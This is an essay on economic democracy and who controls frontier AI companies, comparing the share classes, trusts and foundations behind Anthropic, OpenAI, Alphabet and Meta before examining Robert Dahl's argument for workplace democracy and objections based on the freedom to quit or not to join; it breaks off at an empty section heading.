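# Economic democracy and the control of frontier AI companies

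## Who controls AI companies now, and what economic democracy would change

Economic democracy is the view that the people whom economic organisations govern, or deeply affect, should share control of them. Most of the debate has concerned ordinary firms and their employees. In its best-known argument, the political scientist Robert Dahl held that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in the firm. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise on a larger scale the question of who may decide what a company builds and releases, and by what right. They employ few people compared with the number who use the models, compete with them for work, or would live with the results of a serious mistake. As of December 2026, a handful of founders, trustees and foundation directors hold the deciding votes.

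### What shareholders, directors and managers decide

A company's shareholders rarely decide anything about its products. In an American corporation, they elect the directors, vote on a few large matters such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding legal document), and can put proposals to the annual meeting, most of which only advise the board. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest commitments, and owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. Managers run the business day to day. At an AI developer, they usually decide nearly everything an outsider would care about, including what goes into a model, which tests it has to pass, when it is released and what it refuses to do. Shareholders' votes can therefore influence a release only indirectly, through the directors they elect and the managers those directors appoint.

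An ordinary share carries two kinds of rights. Profit rights entitle the holder to dividends and to part of the price if someone buys the company. Control rights, of which the vote is the most familiar, let the holder make or block the company's decisions. The usual way to separate these rights is dual-class stock, in which the company issues shares with many votes, which the founders generally keep, and sells outside investors shares with few votes or none. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

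Directors' duties to shareholders also limit what a well-meaning board can do. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. A public benefit corporation is a legal form meant to loosen that constraint by requiring directors to weigh a declared public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now use this form.

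### From consultation to control

A stakeholder is anyone with a significant interest in a company's decisions, such as a worker, user, investor or member of the public. Proposals to give stakeholders "a say" can give them very different amounts of power, so it helps to compare the proposals on one scale.

Consultation gives outsiders the least control, because the company asks for their views but remains free to ignore them. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft's AI division opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. The same month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, which gives evaluators far more information but no vote. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes both episodes and sets a stricter test for control. It requires identifiable people who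 can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to make a difference. The paper concludes that most AI laboratories give outsiders no power to stop anything, though outsiders can ask, warn or publish.

A minority of board seats comes next. If workers elected two of a board's seven directors, the other five could outvote them whenever those five agreed. The two would still read the board's papers and question the chief executive, and if the other five split three to two, they could decide the vote by joining the smaller side. Codetermination, a legal requirement that workers elect some of a company's directors, as in Germany, usually falls into this category.

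A veto lets its holder block decisions but not propose them. Its value depends almost entirely on which decisions it covers. A veto over model releases might do more for the public than two board seats, while a veto over moving the headquarters would do almost nothing. A veto also favours the status quo, so it can support caution by delaying a new release or undermine it by blocking a new safety rule.

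Full control, the top of the scale, is the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors and, through them, the chief executive. Workplace democracy means that workers have binding control rights over the management of their firm, so it begins with board seats and excludes consultation alone. Economic democracy is broader because it can also include users and the public, and its supporters disagree about how much control each group should have.

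### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, lists five classes of common stock. Class A is sold to the public and carries one vote per share. Class N has the same profit rights but no votes, except where the law requires them, and its main holders are business partners, including Amazon and Google. Classes F, T and E have votes but no financial claim on the company.

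A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director not chosen by the trust described below. Lichtenberg explains that issuing new stock cannot dilute the share, that its votes follow the split among Class A holders if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, and that it disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The founders also own Class A stock, so their total vote is somewhat above 50.1%. Anthropic warned prospective buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

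Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of the votes but together own only about a tenth of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same voting majority.

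The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, because it holds the single Class T share. The trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority. In October 2026 the trust had one vacancy and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

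In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) writes that the trustees themselves choose who serves as a trustee, for one-year terms, and that the agreement governing the trust is not public. The founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. A formal majority can also give the trust less control than it appears to. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

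The trust can only choose directors and give advice. Anthropic expressly denies it any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board must make the most important decision here, whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model.

Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the staff hold something like a veto, because the founders would need their support to override the trustees. That would be a real but narrow control right, since Class E holders elect no directors.

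Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no single annual election could replace the whole board. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it also slows any future body of voters trying to replace the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, shows this by comparing the arrangement with the annual elections that most large American companies have adopted.

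### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors, a power that OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. On paper, this gives the Foundation more power than Anthropic's trust has. The Foundation itself has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

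Under the same memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This gives the committee a full veto over the decision that most affects outsiders, but the committee has to use it. Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, as Stokel-Walker describes them, a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

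Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which raises doubts about their independence. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, considers the memorandum stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the Foundation mostly handing out grants, but she worries that the prospect of profit may sway directors who serve on both boards. OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Even a clear legal power may fail in practice, as it did when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

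### Google and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are ordinary for-profit corporations with no trust or foundation over their boards. Their founders control them through the older kind of dual-class stock, in which a Class B share carries ten votes and a Class A share carries one. (Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry none.) In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of Meta's, though they owned a far smaller share of each company's stock. Those votes are enough to elect the whole board and to defeat the proposals for one vote per share that outside investors keep bringing to annual meetings.

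Class B shares generally turn into ordinary shares when sold, so founders who sell them also give up votes. Anthropic's Class F share instead lets the founders part with nearly all their stock and keep a majority of the votes. But they can choose only three of Anthropic's seven directors, while Zuckerberg can choose all of Meta's.

Alphabet's directors have the usual duties to shareholders, and because the company is publicly listed, it must follow disclosure rules and faces scrutiny from large investors. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but no body with control over Alphabet exists to protect that mission.

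### Directors with a purpose and no electorate

Workers, users and the public do not elect any of the bodies described so far. Some employees vote because they own shares, and Anthropic's staff will vote on limited matters, but none of the four companies has a board member chosen by its workforce or users as such. The closest thing to public control is the role of California's attorney general, an elected official who negotiated the terms of OpenAI's conversion.

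Anthropic and OpenAI offer a mission instead. Anthropic's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of "those materially affected" by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This differs from what economic democrats want in who can act when the directors get the balance wrong, though the aims may sound similar. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders whose holdings are above a set minimum may sue to enforce the balancing requirement. A user harmed by a model might therefore sue over the harm, but could not sue to enforce that requirement. Experts whom Ortutay consulted pointed out that the directors also have wide latitude in judging whether they are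 benefiting humanity. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

Trustees who answer to neither investors nor voters can protect people outside the electorate, such as foreigners or future generations, and can resist a popular mistake. But the same insulation protects the trustees when they make mistakes themselves. In a paper reported by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream maker, that the guardians of a company's mission will harm its investors. Fried doubts that OpenAI's restructuring solves the problem.

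Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, examined whether the missions bind in practice by comparing the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published the study on the day of Anthropic's flotation. The three companies have quite different legal forms, but in Lévesque's judgement they all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, because training and running models costs so much that each must keep investors willing. Three companies are a small sample, and the comparison cannot show how much worse any of them would have behaved without its special structure, but it does count against relying on the structure alone. Weakening the shareholders might not help much. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard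 Law Review, the pressure that brought Altman back to OpenAI came from Microsoft, which was a supplier as well as an investor, and from staff whom the company could not replace.

Lévesque's conclusions on enforcement are mixed. *Coming Soon* (2026), the summary AI Now released two weeks earlier, says that a stock market listing weakens the incentive to put mission above profit but allows shareholder activism and brings the stricter accountability of securities law. A listed company that misleads investors about something important, including its safety practices, can face a lawsuit or regulatory action. These tools are worth having, since civil society groups can buy shares and bring proposals, and disclosure helps everyone. But Anthropic's founders can outvote any proposal that goes to stockholders generally. And because securities law protects people as investors, a claim under it would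 be that the company deceived shareholders about safety, not that it made the public less safe.

Economic democracy would let some of the people affected choose and dismiss directors, which none of these levers allows. Anthropic's charter already offers a model for this. It has three classes of stock whose holders can vote but have no right to profits, and one of those classes elects most of the board. A company could issue a similar share to a body that its workers elect, or to one that represents users or the public, without giving any of them a right to its profits.

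## Dahl's argument from the democratic state to the democratic firm

Supporters of workplace democracy need to explain why workers should have votes in their firms, which is harder than drafting a share that gives them votes without profits. Robert Dahl, who taught at Yale and wrote about the government of firms for some sixty years, gave his reason most plainly in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). "If democracy is justified in governing the state," he wrote, "then it must also be justified in governing economic enterprises". He added that anyone who rejects democracy in firms implicitly rejects it in the state. This parallel-case argument holds that firms should be democratic because they resemble states in the respects that justify democracy in states.

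In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) proposed that everyone who works in an enterprise should have exactly one vote. These "citizens of the enterprise" would decide how to divide its revenue, and in larger firms they would probably elect a board that could appoint and remove the top executives. The law and the market would still limit their decisions, much as national law limits a town council. German codetermination falls short of this proposal because workers elect only some of the directors.

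### From a better system to a right

In his earlier work, Dahl argued that self-management would be a better system than the alternatives. In *After the Revolution?* (1970) he compared systems of authority by how well they served personal choice, competence and economy of effort, and judged the large corporation "ludicrously far from optimal". In an article for *The New York Review of Books* the same year, he recommended self-management of the kind Yugoslavia had introduced in 1950, where everyone in an enterprise could help choose its workers' council. He acknowledged that Yugoslavia was a one-party state and that he could not predict how the system would affect American productivity. But he thought a modest loss of output might be worth accepting if employees became citizens of the enterprise instead of its subjects.

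Contrary evidence can defeat an argument of that kind. The case would be weaker if self-managed firms turned out to be much poorer, or if workers did not want to govern them. Dahl thought it quite likely that American blue-collar workers would not want to. From the late 1970s he developed another argument, that employees have a moral right to an equal share in governing the firm, whatever the results. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, describes this right as a kind of compensation for having to obey the firm's rules. It would hold even if respecting it benefited nobody else, and a majority of voters could not legitimately vote it away. Dahl called it inalienable and said that members of an association have it whether or not they use it.

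*A Preface to Economic Democracy* argues both that workplace democracy is desirable and that employees have a right to it. If it is only desirable, a legislature can weigh its benefits against its drawbacks and decide either way, but if employees have a right to it, a legislature that refuses it does them an injustice. Mayer rejects the right but has some sympathy for the argument from benefits, and he would leave the decision to the voters.

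### The seven assumptions

Dahl first lists the conditions under which the members of any association have a right to govern it. He then argues that firms meet those conditions and that no property right overrides the members' right to govern.

Mayer traces the core of the first step to the philosopher Carl Cohen. Equals should receive equal treatment. If the members of an association are equal in every respect that matters for governing it, none of them has a claim to more power than the others. In 1977 Dahl listed only two conditions for this: that the association needs binding collective decisions, and that its members are about equally qualified to make them. By 1985 he had seven:

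1. The association's decisions bind all its members. *Dahl thought this open to challenge in firms.*
2. Some process of deliberation comes before a binding decision.
3. Only people who are subject to the decisions should make them.
4. The good of each member deserves equal consideration.
5. Each adult member is the final judge of his or her own interests.
6. The adult members are, on the whole, about equally well qualified to decide which matters need a binding collective decision. *Dahl thought this open to challenge too.*
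7. When several people have equally good claims to something scarce, and it divides into equal shares as votes do, each of them should get an equal share.

The conclusion depends on every assumption in the list. For instance, if some members were much better than the rest at judging what was good for everyone, it would be hard to justify giving all members equal votes.

Dahl took it for granted that states meet these conditions, so his second step was to show that firms do. He expected serious resistance on only two points. One was whether a firm's decisions really bind anyone, since a state can imprison people who disobey and a firm can only dismiss them. Dahl replied that a decision binds when refusal brings "severe sanctions", and that losing one's livelihood is severe enough. (Whether the freedom to quit changes this is a dispute of its own.)

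González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, gives a further reason to doubt that physical force explains why the state should be democratic but the firm need not be. A government forces nobody to do anything when it issues a public apology or decides how to use its own property, yet citizens of a democracy still expect to control such decisions. If democratic control of those decisions is appropriate, firms cannot be exempt from it just because they lack police and prisons.

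Dahl also considered whether employees are qualified to govern a firm. He imagined a modern Plato who argues that shareholders and the managers they appoint know better than the workforce what is good for the company. Dahl first replied that workers have at least as much reason as investors to care about a firm's long-term health, because they usually lose more when it declines, since selling shares is easier than finding a new job. This reply concerns workers' motives and does not show that they have the necessary skill. His second reply addresses the objection more directly. He argued that employees almost always know more about their employer than citizens know about public affairs, so anyone who disqualifies employees should disqualify voters as well. Employees also do not need to be equally good at everything, as long as they can tell which decisions to make themselves and on what terms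 to delegate the rest.

In the last step, Dahl addressed owners who might say that the company is theirs to manage. He accepted a moral right to economic liberty but denied that a right to own and run a corporation follows from it. He regarded corporate ownership as a convention that a democracy may change, and which must therefore give way to a moral right. The economist David Ellerman, in a review of *A Preface to Economic Democracy*, agreed with the conclusion but thought Dahl had attacked the wrong target, because managers' authority over workers comes from the employment contract, not from ownership.

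### The logical form of the parallel

The parallel-case argument does not have to rest on Dahl's seven assumptions. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, restates it in a general form:

- Firms are similar to states in certain features.
- Those features are sufficient to justify democracy in the state.
- Therefore they are sufficient to justify democracy in firms.

Most defenders of Dahl's argument have based the analogy between state and firm on power, comparing managers' power over workers with officials' power over citizens. The analogy could also rest on how deeply a firm's decisions affect the people inside it.

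The argument is useful for testing objections. Suppose a critic says that only those who supply an organisation's capital should govern it. Applied to the state, this principle would give the vote only to people who pay enough tax, as property qualifications once did. The critic must then give up the principle or explain why it applies to firms but not to states.

Such an explanation may well exist, so González-Ricoy adds a condition without which the three-line argument is invalid. Firms, like states, must also lack anything that would block the case for democracy. Even if managers hold the same kind of power as officials, for example, democracy might still be wrong for firms because they face much stiffer competition than states do.

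The condition also affects how strong the conclusion can be. Since further differences between states and firms can matter, the features they share are sufficient to justify democracy only if nothing outweighs them. González-Ricoy therefore claims only a *pro tanto* reason for workplace democracy, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He is also cautious because he assumes, without trying to prove, that the features he discusses justify democracy in the state. And he finds real differences between states and firms in how freely people join and leave, how narrow the organisation's purposes are and how much competition it faces. He thinks that critics exaggerate all three, but that together they make the case for democracy weaker in firms than in states. There may also be differences that nobody has examined yet.

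If Dahl's seven conditions are sufficient, every association that meets them owes its members a vote, including, for example, a professional body that can end its members' careers by expelling them. The comparison with the state then shows only that most people already accept the conditions. This makes Dahl's proof more powerful than an argument from similarity but also easier to refute, because a single association that met all seven conditions and plainly owed its members no vote would disprove it.

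One of González-Ricoy's three differences between states and firms is that firms can have narrower purposes. A company may devote itself to printing Bibles, but a state may not, and people who have signed up to one narrow goal have less need to vote on what they should do. González-Ricoy replies that many people now expect firms to have several aims, and that states also have some fixed ones, such as protecting human rights. The mission that Anthropic's directors have to balance against stockholders' returns is broad. Two people could agree on every word of it and still disagree about whether to release a particular model, and voting is meant to settle disagreements of this sort. The narrow-purpose objection therefore has less force against a frontier AI developer than against a Bible printer.

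Critics have also pointed to the state's final authority. The philosopher Roberto Frega, as reported in Cockburn and Preminger's *Migration and Demos in the Democratic Firm* (2023), holds that states set the ground rules for a whole society while firms only pursue their goals within those rules, so no comparison between them could justify workplace democracy. Cockburn and Preminger reply that if this is a definition, it assumes what it needs to prove, and if it is an observation, it is sometimes false, since the East India Company governed territory and some firms in special economic zones employ their own security forces. They admit that such cases are rare. González-Ricoy's earlier paper gives the more ordinary example of town councils, which also work under rules set by a higher authority, yet local elections are not pointless just because residents can vote in national ones.

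*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) is the fullest defence of the analogy. Written after the 2008 financial crisis, it describes the typical government of investor-owned companies as oligarchic and unequal, and goes through the main objections to comparing firms with states. In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy calls it the most complete study so far, but complains that only its discussion of joining and leaving a firm deals with the nature of managers' authority. He examines that authority himself and concludes that firms should be subject to safeguards comparable to those of a legitimate state, including civil liberties, due process and accountability to the people they govern. This is a broader demand than Dahl's, but it too can be outweighed by other considerations.

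### Power or economic justice

Claudio López-Guerra, whose 2008 critique González-Ricoy discusses, challenges an earlier step in the argument. He is willing to grant that managers and officials exercise similar power, but he argues that we should judge firms by economic justice (roughly, whether the economy shares out its benefits and burdens fairly) and that how power works inside them is irrelevant, or at least much less important. If he is right, then even if the two kinds of power were exactly alike, that would not show that firms should be democratic.

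The first of González-Ricoy's two replies is that he assumes several values matter in judging both firms and states, and asks only whether both have the relevant features. He accepts that he would have to reconsider his conclusions if this assumption were wrong. The reply clarifies his position, but gives someone who shares López-Guerra's view no reason to abandon that view.

The second reply is better. López-Guerra assumes that the parallel must rest on power, but it could rest on how profoundly decisions affect people. Work takes up about a third of an adult's life and is a central source of self-esteem. It can also be dangerous. In 2008 the European Union had 2.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 workers, not far below its 2011 rate of 3.5 intentional homicides per 100,000 inhabitants. A theory of economic justice would have to take some account of effects like these.

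González-Ricoy points out that if people should have a say in a company because its decisions affect them, then every stakeholder should have one, not only employees. That would be stakeholder democracy rather than workplace democracy. He sets aside effects on outsiders partly for that reason and partly because only big businesses affect society on a scale comparable to a state's. Frontier AI developers are among the companies most likely to have effects on that scale.

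López-Guerra's objection is more persuasive for some AI decisions than for others. A well-paid engineer who already owns stock would have little to complain about if fair shares were the only test, and taxes could spread a model's profits more widely without giving anyone a vote. But a tax could not undo the release of a model that turned out to be dangerous, so for that decision it matters who had the power to stop it.

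### A model release with employees as the members

Dahl's assumptions describe an association and the people in it, but don't settle who counts as a member. In an ordinary firm, Dahl counted the people who work there as members. Cockburn and Preminger point out that this leaves hard cases, such as agency, temporary and seasonal workers. The choice of members matters far more at an AI company, because a single decision can direct the staff's work and then affect millions of people who have never worked there.

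Suppose that managers propose to release a new model and the employees claim the right to decide. Several of Dahl's assumptions are fairly easily met. The decision binds the employees by his standard, since they have to prepare the model, sell it and deal with its failures or else risk their jobs. Employees already deliberate, for instance in the staff risk assessments before a release at OpenAI. They can judge their own interests as well as anyone else can. They are probably better qualified than the workforce of most firms, because many of them built or tested the model, and the rest need only judge when to rely on those who did. The company could also give each of them one vote.

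Mayer's discussion of public employees helps explain why people outside the firm are a difficulty for Dahl's argument. Police officers, he argues, have no right to elect their own bosses, because law enforcement belongs to all citizens, and officers have a say in who runs it only as citizens. He concludes that public employees fail Dahl's third assumption, that only people who are subject to a decision should make it. But police officers meet that assumption as worded, since they have to obey the law like everyone else. They fail it only if it also means that everyone subject to a decision must have a part in making it.

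On that stronger reading, letting only an AI company's employees vote on a release would be much like letting police officers elect their chief. The comparison is imperfect because a police force is a public body and an AI company is private, so anyone who relies on it must also show that releasing a frontier model is public business.

Dahl's assumption of equal consideration has a similar problem. It covers the good of each member, so the staff could satisfy it by weighing one another's interests and ignoring everyone else's. They might have reason to do so if they own stock, because a release that raises the share price could benefit nearly all of them while most of the risk fell on other people. Staff power also does not always strengthen the body that is supposed to protect the public, as the role of OpenAI's employees in Altman's return showed.

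None of this justifies leaving release decisions with the people who make them now. If the staff are too narrow a group to decide on a release, a chief executive or a handful of founders is even narrower. Employees still have a claim against their managers, and on pay, working hours or discipline it is as strong as in any other firm. But the proof does not show that they have a right to decide on the public's behalf.

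### A model release with the public as the members

If the public are the members, the people who decide more closely match the people affected. Equal consideration then extends to users, bystanders and workers whose jobs the model might replace. The match is incomplete because companies release models across borders, so if "the public" means American voters, most of the world would remain excluded. Dahl's assumption that adults are the final judges of their own interests can hold here too, but it doesn't cover children or future generations, who might have the most at stake in a serious mistake.

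Dahl's assumption that decisions are binding, meaning that people must obey them, is the hardest to apply to frontier AI companies. Releasing a model doesn't require anyone to do anything. Users accept the company's terms and can lose their accounts for breaking them, but this is rarely a severe sanction. People who never use the model may lose work to it or be harmed by its misuse, but these are effects of the release rather than decisions they must obey.

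González-Ricoy gives examples of state decisions that force nobody to do anything but still call for democratic control, such as a decision to alter the physical environment. A model release looks similar, but a government makes such decisions for people whom it also taxes, polices and can imprison, and an AI company has no comparable power over the general public. Anyone who wants to extend Dahl's proof to the public must therefore either argue that some of an AI company's decisions amount to rule over outsiders, or drop the requirement that decisions bind and rely on the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it (the all-affected principle). The second option is simpler, but it replaces one of Dahl's premises with a more controversial one.

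Deliberation is a smaller problem, at least in theory. It now happens inside the company, and much of the evidence about a model's risks stays there. A public vote would mean little unless people could first hear that evidence and debate it.

Dahl himself doubted whether citizens are qualified for decisions like this. In his 1987 essay he listed nuclear strategy, recombinant DNA research and manned space flight among the issues that make democracy difficult. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he thought it had become almost impossible even for top officials to assess the programme's risks properly. He wanted citizens who could judge either such issues or the terms on which to delegate them. A public that could not evaluate a model's safety tests might still be able to decide who should evaluate them and who should have the power to stop a release.

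Equal votes are harder to justify here than among the employees. Dahl's rule gives equal votes only to people with equal claims, and a translator whose work the model replaces has a stronger claim to a say than someone whose life it barely affects. Any single law also affects citizens unequally, but this is tolerable because citizens elect governments that pass many laws, and someone with little at stake in one may have a lot at stake in the next. A single vote on one model would not even things out in this way.

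In his 1970 article, Dahl called the interests of people outside the firm the "most severe problem" for self-management. He considered a board divided equally between representatives of employees, consumers and governments, and thought the United States was more likely to adopt something like it than self-management. But he preferred self-management, partly because consumers do not form a democratic unit that could elect representatives and hold them to account, so governments or organised groups would have to appoint them. He proposed giving employees the votes inside the firm and protecting everyone else through regulation and market pressure. At an AI company, the public would then depend on a regulator having the knowledge and power to stop a release that the employees had approved.

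## Whether the freedom to quit defeats the argument

Dahl thought the threat of dismissal was enough to make a firm's decisions binding. But employees who dislike their managers' decisions can leave much more easily than citizens can leave a country. Three critics have built objections on this difference. Jan Narveson thinks a voluntary association needs no democracy. Richard Arneson thinks good opportunities to leave can replace a vote. Mayer thinks the ease of leaving is irrelevant, and asks instead whether people could have declined to come under the rules. All three reach much the same conclusion about ordinary employees, but their arguments have quite different implications for the many people an AI company affects who never joined it.

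### Voluntary associations

The libertarian philosopher Narveson (1992), in *Democracy and Economic Rights*, took on Dahl's argument directly. In a passage that González-Ricoy quotes, he starts from the fact that firms cannot imprison anyone and concludes that once people have plainly come together by choice, "there simply is no case for imposing" democratic procedures on them. (He wrote part of the paper at a research centre in Ohio, which he thanked for sparing him any democratic decision-making about its affairs.)

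The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority. On their account, telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell you. Either side can end the arrangement, so an employee can "fire" a boss by quitting. González-Ricoy replies that dismissal removes the employee from the firm, but quitting doesn't remove the boss.

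Whether the freedom to quit defeats the argument depends largely on what makes an association "plainly" voluntary. Mayer complains that Narveson and Arneson fail to distinguish the freedom to leave from the freedom not to join. A monk chose his monastery but may find it very hard to leave, while someone who grew up in a small town never chose to live under its council but might be able to move to the next town within a month.

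### Leaving instead of voting

Arneson asks whether a person could realistically go elsewhere. He argues that someone who could leave but stays has accepted the organisation's terms, including the lack of a vote, and so has suffered no injustice. Citizens can seldom leave their country so easily, so he thinks they need a vote to make the consequences they cannot avoid tolerable overall.

Mayer illustrates this with his own job. He could quit his university post tomorrow and teach part-time at several community colleges, try a high school, or apply to McDonald's. He might like a vote in his present job, but an employer who doesn't offer one wrongs him no more than an employer who doesn't offer a six-figure salary. The option to leave can also protect people who stay, because managers who fear losing good staff have a reason to treat them well.

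Arneson accepts that his test gives different results in different places, because leaving is harder in some than in others. Workers in an isolated town with one employer might have a valid claim to a vote in the firm. But if an autocracy bordered a democracy with the same culture and anyone could easily move across, the autocracy's citizens would have a much weaker complaint about having no vote.

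Dahl answered that people often lose so much by leaving a job that membership is "for all practical purposes compulsory". He thought that working for a firm was not significantly more voluntary than being a citizen of a municipality, or perhaps even of a country. González-Ricoy lists several things that make leaving hard. There may be no other job, and some of an employee's skills may be useful only at the present firm. People who leave also lose colleagues and customers they know, and have to spend time searching for work. Some have signed agreements not to work for a competitor. Even free movement may not help much if the alternatives are bad. He imagines an employee in a humiliating job who can change employers without losing anything, but finds that every other available job is just as humiliating.

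The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks quitting is a workable option for only a small minority, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*. The LPE Project's *Worker Voice Worker Power* summarises the historical part of her case. Until the early nineteenth century, many free Americans could credibly threaten to leave wage labour and work for themselves. Industrialisation and the shortage of land for homesteads ended that, and most workers can now only exchange one authoritarian workplace for another.

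Governments could reduce some of these costs, for instance by banning non-compete agreements, but González-Ricoy argues in *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy* (2014) that eliminating them all is neither possible nor desirable. For example, a firm may be more willing to train people who have committed to staying for a while.

Dahl's comparison with a municipality is convincing. His comparison with a country is less convincing, since emigrants usually have to change jobs as well as deal with borders and a new language. But as Mayer saw, the municipality is enough to challenge Arneson's argument, because in America it is often easier to leave a town than a job. If an easy exit could replace a vote, most residents of American towns would have no right to elect their local government. Mayer thinks he has that right however easily he could move.

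This is an appeal to intuition, and Arneson could accept the result, as he does for the autocracy with a democratic neighbour. González-Ricoy gives the intuition some support by comparing two equally ruthless dictatorships, one that lets people leave and one that guards its borders. The open border makes the first regime somewhat less bad, but still far from acceptable. He suggests that easy entry and exit can protect people enough in a brief encounter, such as a boxing match, but not under an authority that affects their basic interests day after day. Town councils have this kind of authority, and he thinks employers do too.

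If that is right, the example of the town also counts against Mayer's argument. Residents keep their right to vote even though they can easily leave, so employees' freedom to leave doesn't show that they lack such a right. Mayer needs to identify some other difference between towns and firms.

### The freedom not to join

He finds it in what he calls the subjection option, which an association offers if people who refuse to join stay free of its rules. Firms offer it because nobody has to obey a company's managers before taking a job there. States and towns do not, since they apply their laws to everyone who lives in the territory and ask for consent later, if at all.

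Mayer thinks this matters because of Dahl's own principle that equals should receive equal treatment. People who impose their power on others have no better claim to it than the people they impose it on, so everyone should share it equally, and the vote compensates people for being compelled to join. An association that recruits members makes them an offer, and one of the terms can be that they have no vote, perhaps in exchange for higher pay. Mayer adds that if unelected management does make firms more profitable, a law requiring workplace democracy should lower wages, because employees could no longer give up their votes in exchange for higher pay.

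Monasteries and private clubs fit this account well. Novices know they will not elect their superiors, and few people think this unjust, though leaving a monastery may be harder than leaving a firm. Immigrants look like a counterexample because they chose to come. Mayer replies that they chose a place to live but could not choose to live there free of its government, so guest workers should have the same vote as natives after a reasonable period.

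His example of the closed shop, where every employee must belong to the union, is weaker. He thinks the union owes its members a vote even though they could have avoided joining by turning down the job. His reason is that joining the firm and joining the union are separate acts, and the employee chose only the first. But a worker who just wants to earn a living, and finds that every available job comes with unelected managers, could similarly say that they did not choose to be under those managers.

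Mayer considers a version of this complaint, which he traces to Marx. Workers without property can refuse any particular employer, but most of them can't refuse all employers. He agrees that this may make the subjection option hollow, but denies that a vote in the firm is the right remedy. If the injustice is that people had no real choice, society should give them one, through a generous welfare state or a redistribution of property. Workers who ran their own firms but owned nothing could still be exploited by whoever lent them capital, as the economist John Roemer had shown.

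Mayer would also let society set a minimum level of worker voice that no contract could remove. This might mean ending dismissal without cause, or requiring unions or "even codetermination". He says full workplace democracy goes as far beyond that minimum as paying every worker the chief executive's salary would beyond a minimum wage. This is still a large concession, because it could put worker-elected directors on boards without anyone having to prove a right to them.

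### The exchange of 2001

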